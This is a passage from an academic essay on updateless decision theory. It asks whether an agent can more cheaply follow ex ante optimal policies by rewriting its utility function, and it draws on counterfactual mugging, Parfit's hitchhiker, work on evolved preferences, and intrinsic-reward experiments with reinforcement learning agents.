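An agent can also change how much it cares about events that it knows did not happen. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post about updateless decision theory, discusses agents with intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds. After the coin lands tails, such an agent still wants things to go well in the world where it landed heads, while an ordinary agent no longer cares about that world. If the agent pays, it has $10 less in the actual world and $100 more in the other one, so it pays if it cares more than a tenth as much about a dollar in the other world as about a dollar in the actual one.

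To reproduce updateless choice in general, the agent has to give every branch the weight it had in the prior. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π[h→a] be the same policy with a as the response to history h. In h, the agent gives action a the value

W(a, h) = EU(π[h→a])

Because EU uses the prior, this value includes branches that the agent now knows are not real, so the agent pays the coin-tosser and the driver and refuses the letter-writer. This single preference gives the right answer in all three problems, and no list of acts to penalize is needed.

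Caring about other branches also helps an agent that never had a chance to prepare, which *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes as "born into" the problem. Once the coin has landed, such an agent has no motive to adopt a penalty that would make it pay. But it will pay if it already cares about other branches and thinks it likely enough that there is a world in which it was born into the heads branch.

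The post compares this with an agent that decides, at some moment, to follow from then on the policy it would have wanted to commit to at that moment. Its behavior depends on the decision theory it starts with. If the predictor made its prediction before that moment, an agent that began as a causal reasoner won't pay, for the same reason it doesn't protect itself from a blackmailer who works from its original source code. An agent that began as an evidential reasoner may still pay, since its decision is evidence of what the predictor expected. The same is true of an agent deciding whether to adopt a penalty.

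An orthodox causal agent keeps its $10 after tails, however much it cares about the heads branch, because paying can't cause anything to happen there. An evidential agent that cares about that branch pays, because it takes its choice as evidence of how the predictor would have treated it on heads.

Mathematical facts also pose a problem. If the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that knows the digit also knows that no possible world has a different one. According to the post, it makes no sense to care about how things go in an impossible world. A commenter suggests that the agent could imagine a bargain that includes a version of itself that doesn't know the digit. It makes sense for that version to plan for either outcome, and the agent that knows the digit would pay to keep the bargain. But the agent would then need a reason to keep a bargain that was never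 actually made.

Even with an ordinary coin, the agent has to work out what happens in the branches it cares about. To compare paying with refusing, it must determine what the predictor would do on heads. In the ten-step problem with 1,023 histories, it may have to consider the other 1,022 each time it acts. If it chooses only its action in the present history, it has the same flaw as UDT1.0 and may get only $10 whichever way the coin lands.

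An earlier self could also choose the agent's values along with its policy. In some versions of updateless decision theory, the agent imagines itself in an earlier state of knowledge, briefly searches for a good policy from there, and then follows it. If it goes back far enough, it no longer knows who or where it is, so it may not know what it will come to care about. The earlier self might therefore choose both a policy and a rule V that turns later experience into a utility function. It would judge the pair by its preferences at the time, including preferences about how its values should develop. An agent that already follows a policy chosen by its earlier self might as well adopt the utility function that V produces.

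It isn't clear that this adds anything. The output of V could count as one more observation, and a policy can already specify what to do after each observation, such as "if you have come to value lollipops, make lollipops". The scheme doesn't reduce the computation either, since the earlier self now has to search through pairs of policies and rules.

### Why some utility function always works

For any policy π, there is a utility function that makes an updateful agent follow it. Let r be a complete record of what the agent has done and observed, and let

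V_π(r) = −(the number of steps in r at which the agent departed from π)

An agent that always follows π scores 0, the highest possible score. Each departure from π lowers the score by 1, and no later action can raise it again. So at every history, the agent does best by following π, whatever it believes about coins, drivers or termites.

So there is always a utility function that produces the ex ante optimal policy, but this doesn't help an agent that can't compute the policy. For the ten-step problem, V_π just restates the table of π's responses to each of the 1,023 histories, so the agent must find the best policy before it can write the function down.

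Some economists hold that a preference only describes what someone chooses. On their view, following a table is no different from preferring to do what the table prescribes. Others hold that a preference is a mental state that causes choices. If they are right, an agent that wants to change its preferences needs a mental state it can acquire. A dislike of breaking promises would be easier to acquire than a dislike of 1,023 unrelated actions.

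Only compact changes are therefore of interest, and most policies can't be produced by one. The ten-step problem has 2^1,023 policies, and 100-bit descriptions can specify at most 2^100 of them, which is fewer than one in 10^277. A short description is useful only if some good policy has a simple pattern. For example, "Repay what you borrow" is four words long and covers loans from lenders the borrower hasn't met yet.

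A useful change must be short and also take little computation to apply, so that the agent can tell from its present situation what its new preference requires. For example, a borrower usually knows whether she owes someone money. The rule "Do whatever was best in expectation before you observed anything" is short and describes the best policy exactly, but an agent that wants to apply it has to do the whole computation. An agent that cares about all branches in proportion to their prior probability has the same difficulty.

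### What others have to detect

A changed preference helps the agent only if it affects how others behave. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker must be able to predict whether the agent will pay, though she doesn't need to know anything about its utility function. She might judge by the agent's face, its reputation or what she knows of its character. If the change has no effect on any of these, the agent pays its fare whenever it gets a ride but is no more likely to get one.

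Suppose the ride is worth v to the agent and costs f, and the driver judges correctly with probability p, whichever kind of agent she meets. An agent that pays has an expected gain of p(v − f). An agent that doesn't pay gets a ride only when the driver is wrong, so its expected gain is (1 − p)v. Being a payer is better if

p > v / (2v − f)

If the ride costs $10,000 and is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, becoming a payer is the better choice as long as the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.3% of the time. That threshold rises to 75% if the ride is worth $15,000, and to about 95% if it is worth $10,500. When the ride is worth little more than the fare, the agent should become a payer only if the driver is a very good judge.

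A penalty can also leave an agent worse off if nobody notices it. If the blackmailer doesn't foresee that the agent will refuse, he makes his demand anyway, and the agent loses $5,000 instead of $1,000.

### When distorted preferences pay

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study how changed preferences do in whole populations. They model each player as maximizing their real payoff plus some distortion of it, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, whose degree can be positive, negative or zero. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, a player gets a higher real payoff with some nonzero degree of distortion than with none. The theorem assumes that the players can see each other's preferences and that the other player has no distortion.

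A distortion affects a player's payoff directly, by changing what the player does, and indirectly, by changing how the other player responds. An undistorted player is already making the best response to the other, so a slight change in its own action barely lowers its payoff, which is nearly flat around its maximum. The change in the other player's response usually affects the payoff more. If a small positive distortion harms the player, a small negative one helps.

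We can read one example in their paper as two firms choosing how much to produce. With one choice of numbers, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y makes a profit of (10 − ½y − x)x. Suppose a firm becomes overconfident and chooses its output as though the price were 0.5 higher than it is.

| Firm's preferences | Own output | Rival's output | Own real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm overconfident | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
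| Firm overconfident, rival can see it | 4.27 | 3.93 | 16.07 |
| Firm overconfident, rival can't see it | 4.25 | 4.00 | 15.94 |
| Both firms overconfident and aware of it | 4.20 | 4.20 | 15.54 |

If the rival can see that the firm is overconfident, the rival produces less and the firm earns slightly more. Otherwise, the firm just produces too much. If both firms become overconfident, both are worse off than before, so the gain may disappear if others can change their preferences too.

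In the evolutionary part of the model, types with higher real payoffs spread and other types decline. Heifetz and colleagues show that the population never settles on players who maximize their real payoff. In one of their examples, overconfidence survives even when players see each other's preferences with some random error. They couldn't extend this result to games in general, because a game with noisy signals usually has many equilibria and the model doesn't determine which one the players reach.

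The main theorem also leaves out most of the choices that matter for keeping promises, because it covers only actions that can vary smoothly, like a firm's output. The hitchhiker either pays or doesn't, and one with a penalty of $1 or even $9,999 behaves like one with no penalty. A slight distortion of the utility function therefore brings no benefit. The penalty changes the hitchhiker's choice only if it exceeds the money saved by not paying.

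In other models, where games have a few fixed choices, the outcome depends on whether players can see each other's preferences. If they can, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome. If they can't, a stable population must play as people who care only about their real payoffs might, and an inefficient outcome can persist.

Suppose the members of a population meet in pairs and each choose $10 or $20. They get the amount they chose if their choices match and nothing if they don't. Everyone currently chooses $10. If preferences are invisible, a newcomer who chooses $20 gets nothing. But if a few newcomers can occasionally recognize each other, they can choose $20 when they do and $10 otherwise, so they do better than everyone else. A small chance of recognition may be enough to move a population away from an inefficient outcome of this kind.

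Critics object that these models assume people's preferences are visible. Someone who looks trustworthy but isn't gets the ride without paying, and once such people are common, looking trustworthy no longer helps anyone. A full explanation would have to show why preferences remain visible when many people would gain by hiding theirs.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions make some preferences visible. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987), he gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need to trust each other, being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage. Frank models which tastes would help people bind themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. These tastes are very different from those in conventional models of rational choice.

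Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back when calculation favours cheating, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Both emotions work like the penalties above. Suppose someone steals a $300 bicycle, and its owner would have to give up $400 in wages to get it back. On money alone, she should let it go, and a thief who knows this has little to fear. But if her anger at letting it go would outweigh the $100 difference, she will go after him. A thief who can tell that she has a temper may therefore decide not to steal her bicycle.

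Heath White, commenting on Pruss's post, observes that people often feel guilty and face disapproval when they break a commitment. He adds that many have found these reactions stronger than the approval people get from themselves and others for keeping one. This fits Pruss's reason for penalizing broken commitments instead of rewarding kept ones.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran experiments in which they could observe people's promises, lies and beliefs. The results were consistent with people trying to meet others' expectations to avoid guilt. If so, a promise affects behaviour partly by raising the other person's expectations, which increases the guilt of letting that person down.

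A penalty of this kind grows with the temptation to break the commitment. Suppose an agent feels $1.20 worth of guilt for every dollar by which it falls short of what someone expects. If the driver expects $10,000, the agent would feel $12,000 worth of guilt for paying nothing, so it pays the full amount. If she expects $1,000, it pays $1,000. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one works even if the agent doesn't know the fare in advance. But the agent would also pay anyone who convinced it that they expected money.

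Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, ask how much of Frank's theory can be kept if one rejects the game theory it is based on. They interpret Frank as relying on Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization, which they consider discredited. A constrained maximizer keeps its utility function but holds back from maximizing it when dealing with others who will do the same. It is hard to explain why it would still hold back once the others have done their part.

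This objection doesn't apply to a person whose guilt outweighs the gain from cheating. She prefers to keep her word, so an ordinary updateful calculation leads her to keep it, and she doesn't have to hold back from what she wants. But her guilt has to be present when she has the chance to cheat, even if nobody would ever find out.

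## Whether a changed utility function saves computation

A person who feels guilty about breaking promises can decide whether to keep one with little computation, because she doesn't have to think about any other history. She didn't have to search for this guilt, since natural selection and her upbringing supplied it. An agent that designs a change to its own utility function has to find that change first, using the same limited computer or brain that it needs for planning. We have to count the computation this search takes when we judge whether the change saves any.

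### Comparing programs on the same machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because finding that action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. The paper's example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. An agent could also try to choose the best calculations to do before it acts, but this choice takes time too and is often harder than the original problem.

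They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs. Take a machine M, the set L_M of all programs it can run, and an environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results when M runs program l in E. A bounded optimal program is one with the highest value:

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

A program that thinks slowly is less valuable because it misses opportunities. Suppose a driver stops for the hitchhiker and waits one minute for an answer. A program that needs an hour to find the best reply does no better than one that never replies, and a program that accepts at once does far better than either.

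To test whether changing the utility function saves computation, we can compare two programs on the same machine. One keeps the original utility function and spends all its time planning. The other spends part of its time looking for a different utility function and the rest planning with it. We score both by the original utility function. If the second program scores higher, its search was worth the time.

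### Finding, checking and using the change

The agent has to find a suitable change, check it for side effects, and then apply it whenever it makes a decision. Let F be the work of finding the change and S the work of checking it. Let c be the work per decision without the change and c′ the work per decision with it. Over N decisions, the change saves work if F + S + N·c′ is less than N·c. When c′ is less than c, this means

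N > (F + S) / (c − c′)

If a trader spends 10 hours finding a new preference and 20 hours checking it, and it then saves her five minutes of thought on every deal, she breaks even after 360 deals. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) similarly distinguishes the resources used to construct an agent from those used in its interactions. An updateless agent faces both of the major problems he identifies with maximizing expected utility, which are the computation it takes and the need to choose a policy in advance.

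c depends on what the agent would otherwise do. If it would compare whole policies each time it met a predictor, c is enormous, and almost any change to its utility function saves computation. For an updateful agent that plans only from its present situation, c is much smaller. A new term in that agent's utility function usually adds a little computation, because the agent has to check whether the term applies.

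Adding a large enough term to the utility function can reduce even an updateful agent's computation. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, points out that a decision takes little thought if one act is clearly better than all the others, and that this depends on the agent's utilities. So an agent can make its decisions easier by changing its utilities. For example, an agent that values obeying orders can maximize its expected utility by doing what it is told. Intentions and habits may work similarly, since someone who dislikes abandoning a plan need not reconsider it at every step.

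The penalty has to be large to save computation. Suppose a borrower could spend the money she owes in twenty ways, and knows that none of them would gain her more than $800 over repaying. With a penalty of $1,000 for not repaying, she can repay without evaluating any of the twenty. If the penalty only just exceeded her gain from the best one, she would have to work out what that gain was.

In Ellsberg's paradox, an urn holds 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but also prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". No assignment of utilities to the prizes alone can explain both choices. The chapter suggests that people may prefer bets with known odds because this spares them the work of estimating unknown ones, which would be the preference's only benefit.

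### Ten candidates or two billion

An agent that changes its utility function can avoid most of the search for the best policy. With two actions, two observations and five steps, the agent could face 31 different histories, and choosing one of two actions in each gives about 2.1 billion policies. Adding one term to the utility function, such as a dislike of breaking promises or of leaving favours unreturned, can determine what the agent does in many of those histories, so the agent might compare only ten such terms.

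To judge a new term in its utility function, the agent has to work out what it would do in each history if it had the term, how any predictors would respond, and how well all this would turn out by its original utility function. If it considers only ten candidate terms, it could just as well consider ten short policies, such as "repay what you borrow". A policy already states what the agent will do, so the agent wouldn't have to predict its own behaviour.

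The table below gives a rough count of the work. Predicting behaviour means planning backwards through the 1,024 complete records of actions and observations, while scoring adds up one term for each of the 32 complete sequences of observations.

| Search | Candidates | Predicting behaviour, per candidate | Scoring, per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy | 2.1 billion | 0 | 32 | about 69 billion |
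| Ten utility terms | 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 10,560 |
| Ten short policies | 10 | 0 | 32 | 320 |

Evaluating ten utility terms takes far less computation than the full search, but 33 times as much as evaluating ten short policies. The estimate for utility terms may be too low when there are predictors, because the modified agent's behaviour can depend on how predictors treat it, which depends on what they expect it to do. The agent may have to guess how it would behave after the change, work out how the predictors would respond, and check whether it would then behave as it guessed.

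Allowing longer descriptions doesn't give utility functions an advantage either. There are at most 2^100 utility functions with 100-bit descriptions, and at most 2^100 policies with descriptions of that length. An updateful agent needs some commitment to keep it following a short policy when it is tempted to depart from it, but that doesn't make a good utility function easier to find than a good short policy.

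### What later planning adds

One reply to this objection is that "repay what you borrow" doesn't specify which actions a borrower should take. She may need to sell her car, work extra shifts or find out where the lender now lives. Suppose the lender lives across a river with ten bridges, any of which may be closed when she goes to repay. A table of responses would need an entry for each of the 1,024 patterns of open and closed bridges, but a borrower who wants to repay can use a map and the day's news to find a route for the one pattern that occurs.

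A short policy such as "cross by the nearest open bridge" covers every pattern of open and closed bridges, but whoever writes it has to know in advance that bridges will matter. "Do whatever will best get the money to the lender" also covers banks and couriers, but the borrower has to plan towards a goal to follow it, so it is effectively a utility function.

Changing the utility function is most useful when the agent must take many steps to keep its commitment, in conditions it will only learn about later. It has no advantage over the rule "pay" in counterfactual mugging, where the agent only has to hand over $10.

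Some economists use a similar argument to explain why we evolved preferences instead of fixed behaviour. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, note that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual knows where the food is. An individual that wants food and uses what it knows to find it combines the two kinds of information.

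Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager, who knows more about daily operations. In their model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. Its rate of reproduction depends on how much of each food it gets. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, natural selection could fix the best behaviour directly. If the chances change too quickly for that but the animal can observe them, it does better with a utility function that matches its rate of reproduction. With two foods, three places and three possible levels for each chance, a table of fixed responses would need 729 entries, while the utility function stays the same for every combination.

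Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies individuals who repeatedly choose between options and learn about the payoffs only by trying them (a bandit problem). He shows that a utility function based on expected offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets individuals adapt quickly to any distribution of payoffs without needing any beliefs about probabilities. He also shows that any rule that is optimal for every distribution must produce choices that imply this utility function. A short policy could therefore do equally well only by choosing as someone with that utility function would, though an animal that follows the policy needn't represent utility in its brain.

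Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution. One alternative is that we evolved simple heuristics, each suited to one kind of problem. Such rules can also use local information. *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation* evolved a rule that sets how much energy an animal should store, depending on how much food is available. It penalized complex rules by having them raise the animal's metabolic rate. A rule like this may be good enough if the animal needs to respond to only one or two quantities.

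### Wanting food instead of offspring

Robson and Robalino argue that individuals can do better by wanting things other than offspring, even though natural selection depends on reproduction, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, picks B a third of the time. It can expect about 1.56 offspring from its final choice, compared with 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A.

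*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) gives a different reason, that individuals misjudge their information. In its model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success might mean living long enough to reproduce. It receives a signal about each probability and interprets both by the same rule, even if one signal is much less reliable. Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of accepting and δ the agent's estimate of it. If success has utility 1 and the act of accepting has utility y, the agent accepts whenever y + δ > 0.

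An agent that interprets its signals correctly does best with y = 0, so it should care only about success. In general, the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

In other words, the agent should be indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is random noise between 0 and 1. The best y is 1/3, which makes the agent succeed 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% when y = 0. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the added utility makes up for a little under half of the loss from not knowing q.

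Knowing the average error in the agent's estimates isn't enough to find the best y. Suppose the true advantage of accepting is 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the agent's estimate. When the agent estimates 0.4, the truth is only 0.3, so an agent that usually makes estimates like this is too optimistic on average. But when it estimates −0.1, the truth is 0.05, and it wrongly rejects. Accepting is better whenever δ is above −0.2, so the best y is 0.2, which makes the agent accept more often despite its optimism. An agent designing its own preferences would therefore have to know how it errs in close decisions.

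The same taste may also have to work in different situations. An agent may judge the dangers of a hunting trip well but the risk of famine badly. If it likes steak enough to eat any steak within reach, it may also hunt when it shouldn't. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it usually helps to add a second term to the utility function that makes it unpleasant to pass up a steak within reach, but the designer then has to find two numbers instead of one.

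They argue that natural selection can adjust a taste more easily than it can supply knowledge. Selection can favour animals that like carrots slightly more, however complicated the reasons that carrots are healthy. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take trial and error over a far larger range of possible brains. Even adjusting a taste takes many generations, but an individual that inherits the taste has an F of zero because the search has already been done. An agent that designs its own preferences has to do that search within its own lifetime.

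### Experiments with artificial agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Designers usually reward it for exactly what they want. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether a program with limited abilities might better achieve what its designer wants if it were rewarded for something else.

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. From some positions it has to plan eight steps ahead to find a path to a worm, and if it can't, it wanders at random. The researchers added a second reward, for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location, and searched for the best weights for the two rewards at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

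The added reward helped the bird a great deal at planning depths 1 to 7. In some cases, the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward alone. The added reward didn't help at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan at all, or at depth 8 and above, where it already does as well as possible.

In three further experiments, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but had other limitations. In one, it couldn't see the worm until reaching it. In the others, its model of the world was wrong about a dark room or a strong wind, and the added rewards encouraged it to avoid places it predicted badly and to try actions it had rarely taken. The table shows how many worms the bird ate per step, alongside a comparison agent's result. In the first row, the comparison agent can't see the worm either, but keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other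 two, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the places the bird models badly.

| Limitation | Moving at random | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Wrong about the dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wrong about the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The best weights for the dark room also worked well in the wind, and vice versa. A single set of rounded weights did nearly as well as the best in both, so a designer might be able to search for a reward once and use it in several environments. A fifth experiment used a standard task in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for height helped at all but the coarsest setting of the learning program.

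These results don't resolve the objection about short policies. A bird that can't see the worm and gets rewards for doing what it hasn't done lately will tend to patrol the corridors. A rule telling it to visit them in turn might work just as well, but Sorg and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't count the computation needed to find the rewards, which involved running the bird in its environment with many different weights.

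*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counts the computation used to search for a better reward. Mitigation is weak if a limited agent would do better with a reward other than the designer's, and strong if it still does better when the search uses some of its own computing time. One part of the paper's agent keeps the designer's reward and uses it to choose rewards for the other part, which plans and acts.

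In a small foraging task, this agent was compared with ordinary agents that planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, planning fewer steps ahead and spending some of the time searching for a reward function worked better. With more time, the ordinary agent did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. The pattern was similar in larger tasks, but the thresholds differed. For example, the threshold was 8 milliseconds in one foraging task and 2 in another. When the agents also had to learn how these two environments worked, searching for a reward function was better at every setting tested.

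The next experiment used the board game Othello, with 30,000 games in each of 12 trials. At one setting, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per move. But when both agents had the same amount of time, the agent that searched scored better than the one that didn't.

In a task where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, no single reward helped much. The agent did well only when it learned to switch between rewards depending on the situation. This counts against a lasting change to one's utility function, unless the new function is complex enough to cover all the situations.

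Several of these agents used a method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) that improves the reward in small steps while the agent is running. Even so, *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) says that computing the best reward is still a big challenge and that the exhaustive search used in the earliest work doesn't scale to larger problems.

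### Checking for side effects

Later work on reward design also shows why checking can take a lot of computation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) discusses proxy goals, which lead to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but to radically different behaviour in some new ones. If situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour are rare in training, a program that learned the wrong goal may score almost as well as one that learned the right one.

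An agent that tests a new utility function by simulation faces the same problem. Suppose it compares ten candidates, and its lifetime payoff can vary by at most $1,000. By a standard statistical bound, about 1,200 simulated lifetimes per candidate are enough to estimate all ten average payoffs to within $50, with 95% confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many histories are possible, so sampling greatly reduces the computation needed to score the candidates.

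But suppose one candidate leads to a loss of $1,000,000 in one lifetime out of 10,000. This lowers the candidate's value by $100 on average, yet there is an 89% chance that none of the 1,200 simulations will include the loss. To be 95% sure of seeing it, the agent would need about 30,000 simulations. It can reduce that number by looking for situations where its new and old utility functions conflict, such as promises with very high stakes, though an agent with limited abilities may overlook the one that causes the loss.

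A short policy also needs checking, but its effects are usually easier to foresee. An agent with a new utility function will look for ways to satisfy it. For example, the hitchhiker's bonus for paying drivers gave it a reason to walk back into the desert. A utility function is more useful than a short policy because it lets the agent plan flexibly, but that flexibility also gives the agent more behaviour to check.

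### Limited planning and predictors

None of these experiments or evolutionary models includes a predictor. Where the next worm appears doesn't depend on what the bird would do in some other history. The Othello opponent was a fixed program that used the same strategy whatever reward the agent adopted. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues look for individual rewards that make a team of agents perform better than it would with one shared reward. But all the members want the same result, so none of them needs to convince another that it will accept a loss.

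Russell and Subramanian mention a result by Neyman in which other players do respond. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, two players with unlimited abilities will always betray each other. But a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The players benefit from their limited memories without changing their utility functions.

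The bird no longer benefited from a different reward once it could plan eight steps ahead. But when an agent's behavior is being predicted, better planning doesn't remove the need to change its utility function. An updateful agent in counterfactual mugging refuses to pay even with unlimited computing power, so it would still benefit from a penalty for refusing.

The method for choosing a reward could still apply. Bratman and colleagues define the best reward as the one that gives the highest expected value by the designer's standard when the agent acts on it. This expected value is calculated before the outcome is known, so a designer who used it for counterfactual mugging would count the $100 won on heads as well as the $10 paid on tails, and choose a reward that makes the agent pay.

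The two-part agent would be less reliable at committing itself, because the part that keeps the designer's reward can replace the other part's reward at any time. If that part reconsidered after seeing tails, and judged only by what could still happen, it would remove the penalty for refusing to pay. A predictor who foresaw this would pay nothing on heads. So the agent could save computation by using different rewards and still be unable to commit itself.

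Finding the right change by experience may also take longer when predictors are involved. In the foraging tasks, one of the methods Bratman and colleagues use keeps each reward for a number of simulated steps before judging it, because early results can mislead. A borrower who wanted to learn how lenders respond to a new disposition would have to keep it until they noticed. If that took a year, trying ten dispositions would take ten years, and she would probably do better to work out in advance what her lenders want.

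## Choosing between a rewrite and other cheap commitments

A borrower who has worked out what her lenders want can provide it in three ways without rewriting her utility function. She could use targeted precommitment, such as signing a contract that penalizes default. She could make a general resolution to do, in every situation, what she would have committed herself to beforehand. Or she could use approximate updatelessness, estimating whenever a debt falls due how much her readiness to repay affects her chances of getting loans.

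Parfit's hitchhiker is a good case for comparing them, because any of the four might get the agent out of the desert.

### Binding a single act

A targeted precommitment binds an agent's decision in one kind of situation it foresees, without changing its utility function. Suppose the hitchhiker can phone a lawyer, who draws up a contract under which the hitchhiker forfeits $20,000 if it doesn't pay the driver her $10,000 fare. In town, it compares losing $10,000 with losing $20,000, and pays.

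Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding oneself. An agent may have an extra option, which lets it choose now the outcome of a whole course of action, or it may have extra willpower, so that it carries out whatever it plans. Meacham also describes partial binding, where the agent fixes what it will do if a certain situation comes up and leaves its other choices open, roughly as the hitchhiker's contract does.

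The contract takes little computation. The hitchhiker only has to check that committing to pay is worthwhile and set a penalty larger than the fare. It has few side effects to check for, because a contract with one driver gives it no reason to pay anyone else. The contract ends when the driver has her money.

But the hitchhiker needs advance warning, a commitment device that works, and a new contract for each new kind of situation. In the original problem, the driver has no way to enforce payment. Even when a device exists, *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) points out that removing options can have serious drawbacks. For example, a hitchhiker that hands over its bank card in the desert can't use the card to pay a doctor in town. The time spent on contracts also adds up. If each contract takes an hour to arrange, and finding and checking a new preference takes thirty hours, the new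 preference saves time once the hitchhiker needs more than thirty contracts.

### Resolving to act as one would have committed to act

With a general resolution, the agent needs no list of situations. Meacham's cohesive decision theory makes the idea exact. Let a strategy S assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, its utilities and the acts available. The agent calculates the cohesive expected utility of S as it would that of a policy, from its initial beliefs ic and initial utility function iu:

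CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, and ic(w : S) is the probability of w supposing that the agent follows S, which can be read causally or evidentially. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem it now faces.

In town, the hitchhiker compares a strategy of paying drivers with one of not paying them and chooses to pay, even if it had never thought about drivers before. Meacham stresses that the theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, so it covers cases for which nobody could have drawn up a contract.

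Meacham also gives a second version, in which the agent uses its present utilities and averages over what it now thinks its initial beliefs might have been. If the agent's preferences have changed, the first version has it act on its original utility function, while the second has it act on the new one. Both versions leave open what "initial" means. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and finds it arbitrary to use the ones it actually started with.

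The hitchhiker has only two strategies to compare, but where predictors respond to many histories together, following the resolution means searching through whole policies.

Cohesive decision theory also assumes that the agent will follow the best strategy. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Suppose going is worth 10 to her if she stays sober and −50 if she drinks, while staying home is worth 0. If she has an 80% chance of drinking at the bar, going has an expected value of −38. The theory still recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

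### Leaving the choice to a successor

An updateful agent could also replace its whole decision procedure. Decision theorists use "Son of X" for what an agent using decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to meet predictors would become Son of CDT, which pays any driver who predicts its behavior by examining it after the change. An agent that rewrites its utility function has fewer successors to choose from, because they can differ from it only in what they want.

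Son of X is hard to reason about because we have to work out what X would choose to become before we can predict how that agent would treat a driver. A designer who had good reasons to want such an agent could presumably describe it directly. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. One could reply that if we trust X to make decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself.

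A more practical problem is when to commit. Suppose an agent with little computing power chooses the program it will run when it has more. If it thinks too briefly, its estimates are poor and it may choose a terrible program. If it thinks for too long, it may work out what others have already committed to and find that its best response is to give in. When several agents are in this position, each has a reason to commit before it has thought enough. An agent that rewrites its utility function has the same problem, but a hasty choice puts less at risk if the agent changes only its attitude to unpaid debts.

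### Whether preferences have to change at all

A resolution is an easy way to commit only if the agent keeps it, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can. Derek Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. On his view, the hitchhiker would be rational to swallow a pill that makes it pay, but paying would still be irrational. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that no pill is necessary, because a rational agent can carry out a plan with the preferences it already has.

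Gauthier's test compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. A hitchhiker that pays is alive and $10,000 poorer, but it would be dead if it had never planned to pay, so it should carry out the plan. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, an agent that pays is $10 worse off than if it had never planned to, so by this test it should keep the money. Gauthier's view therefore supports only some of the payments that the ex ante optimal policy prescribes.

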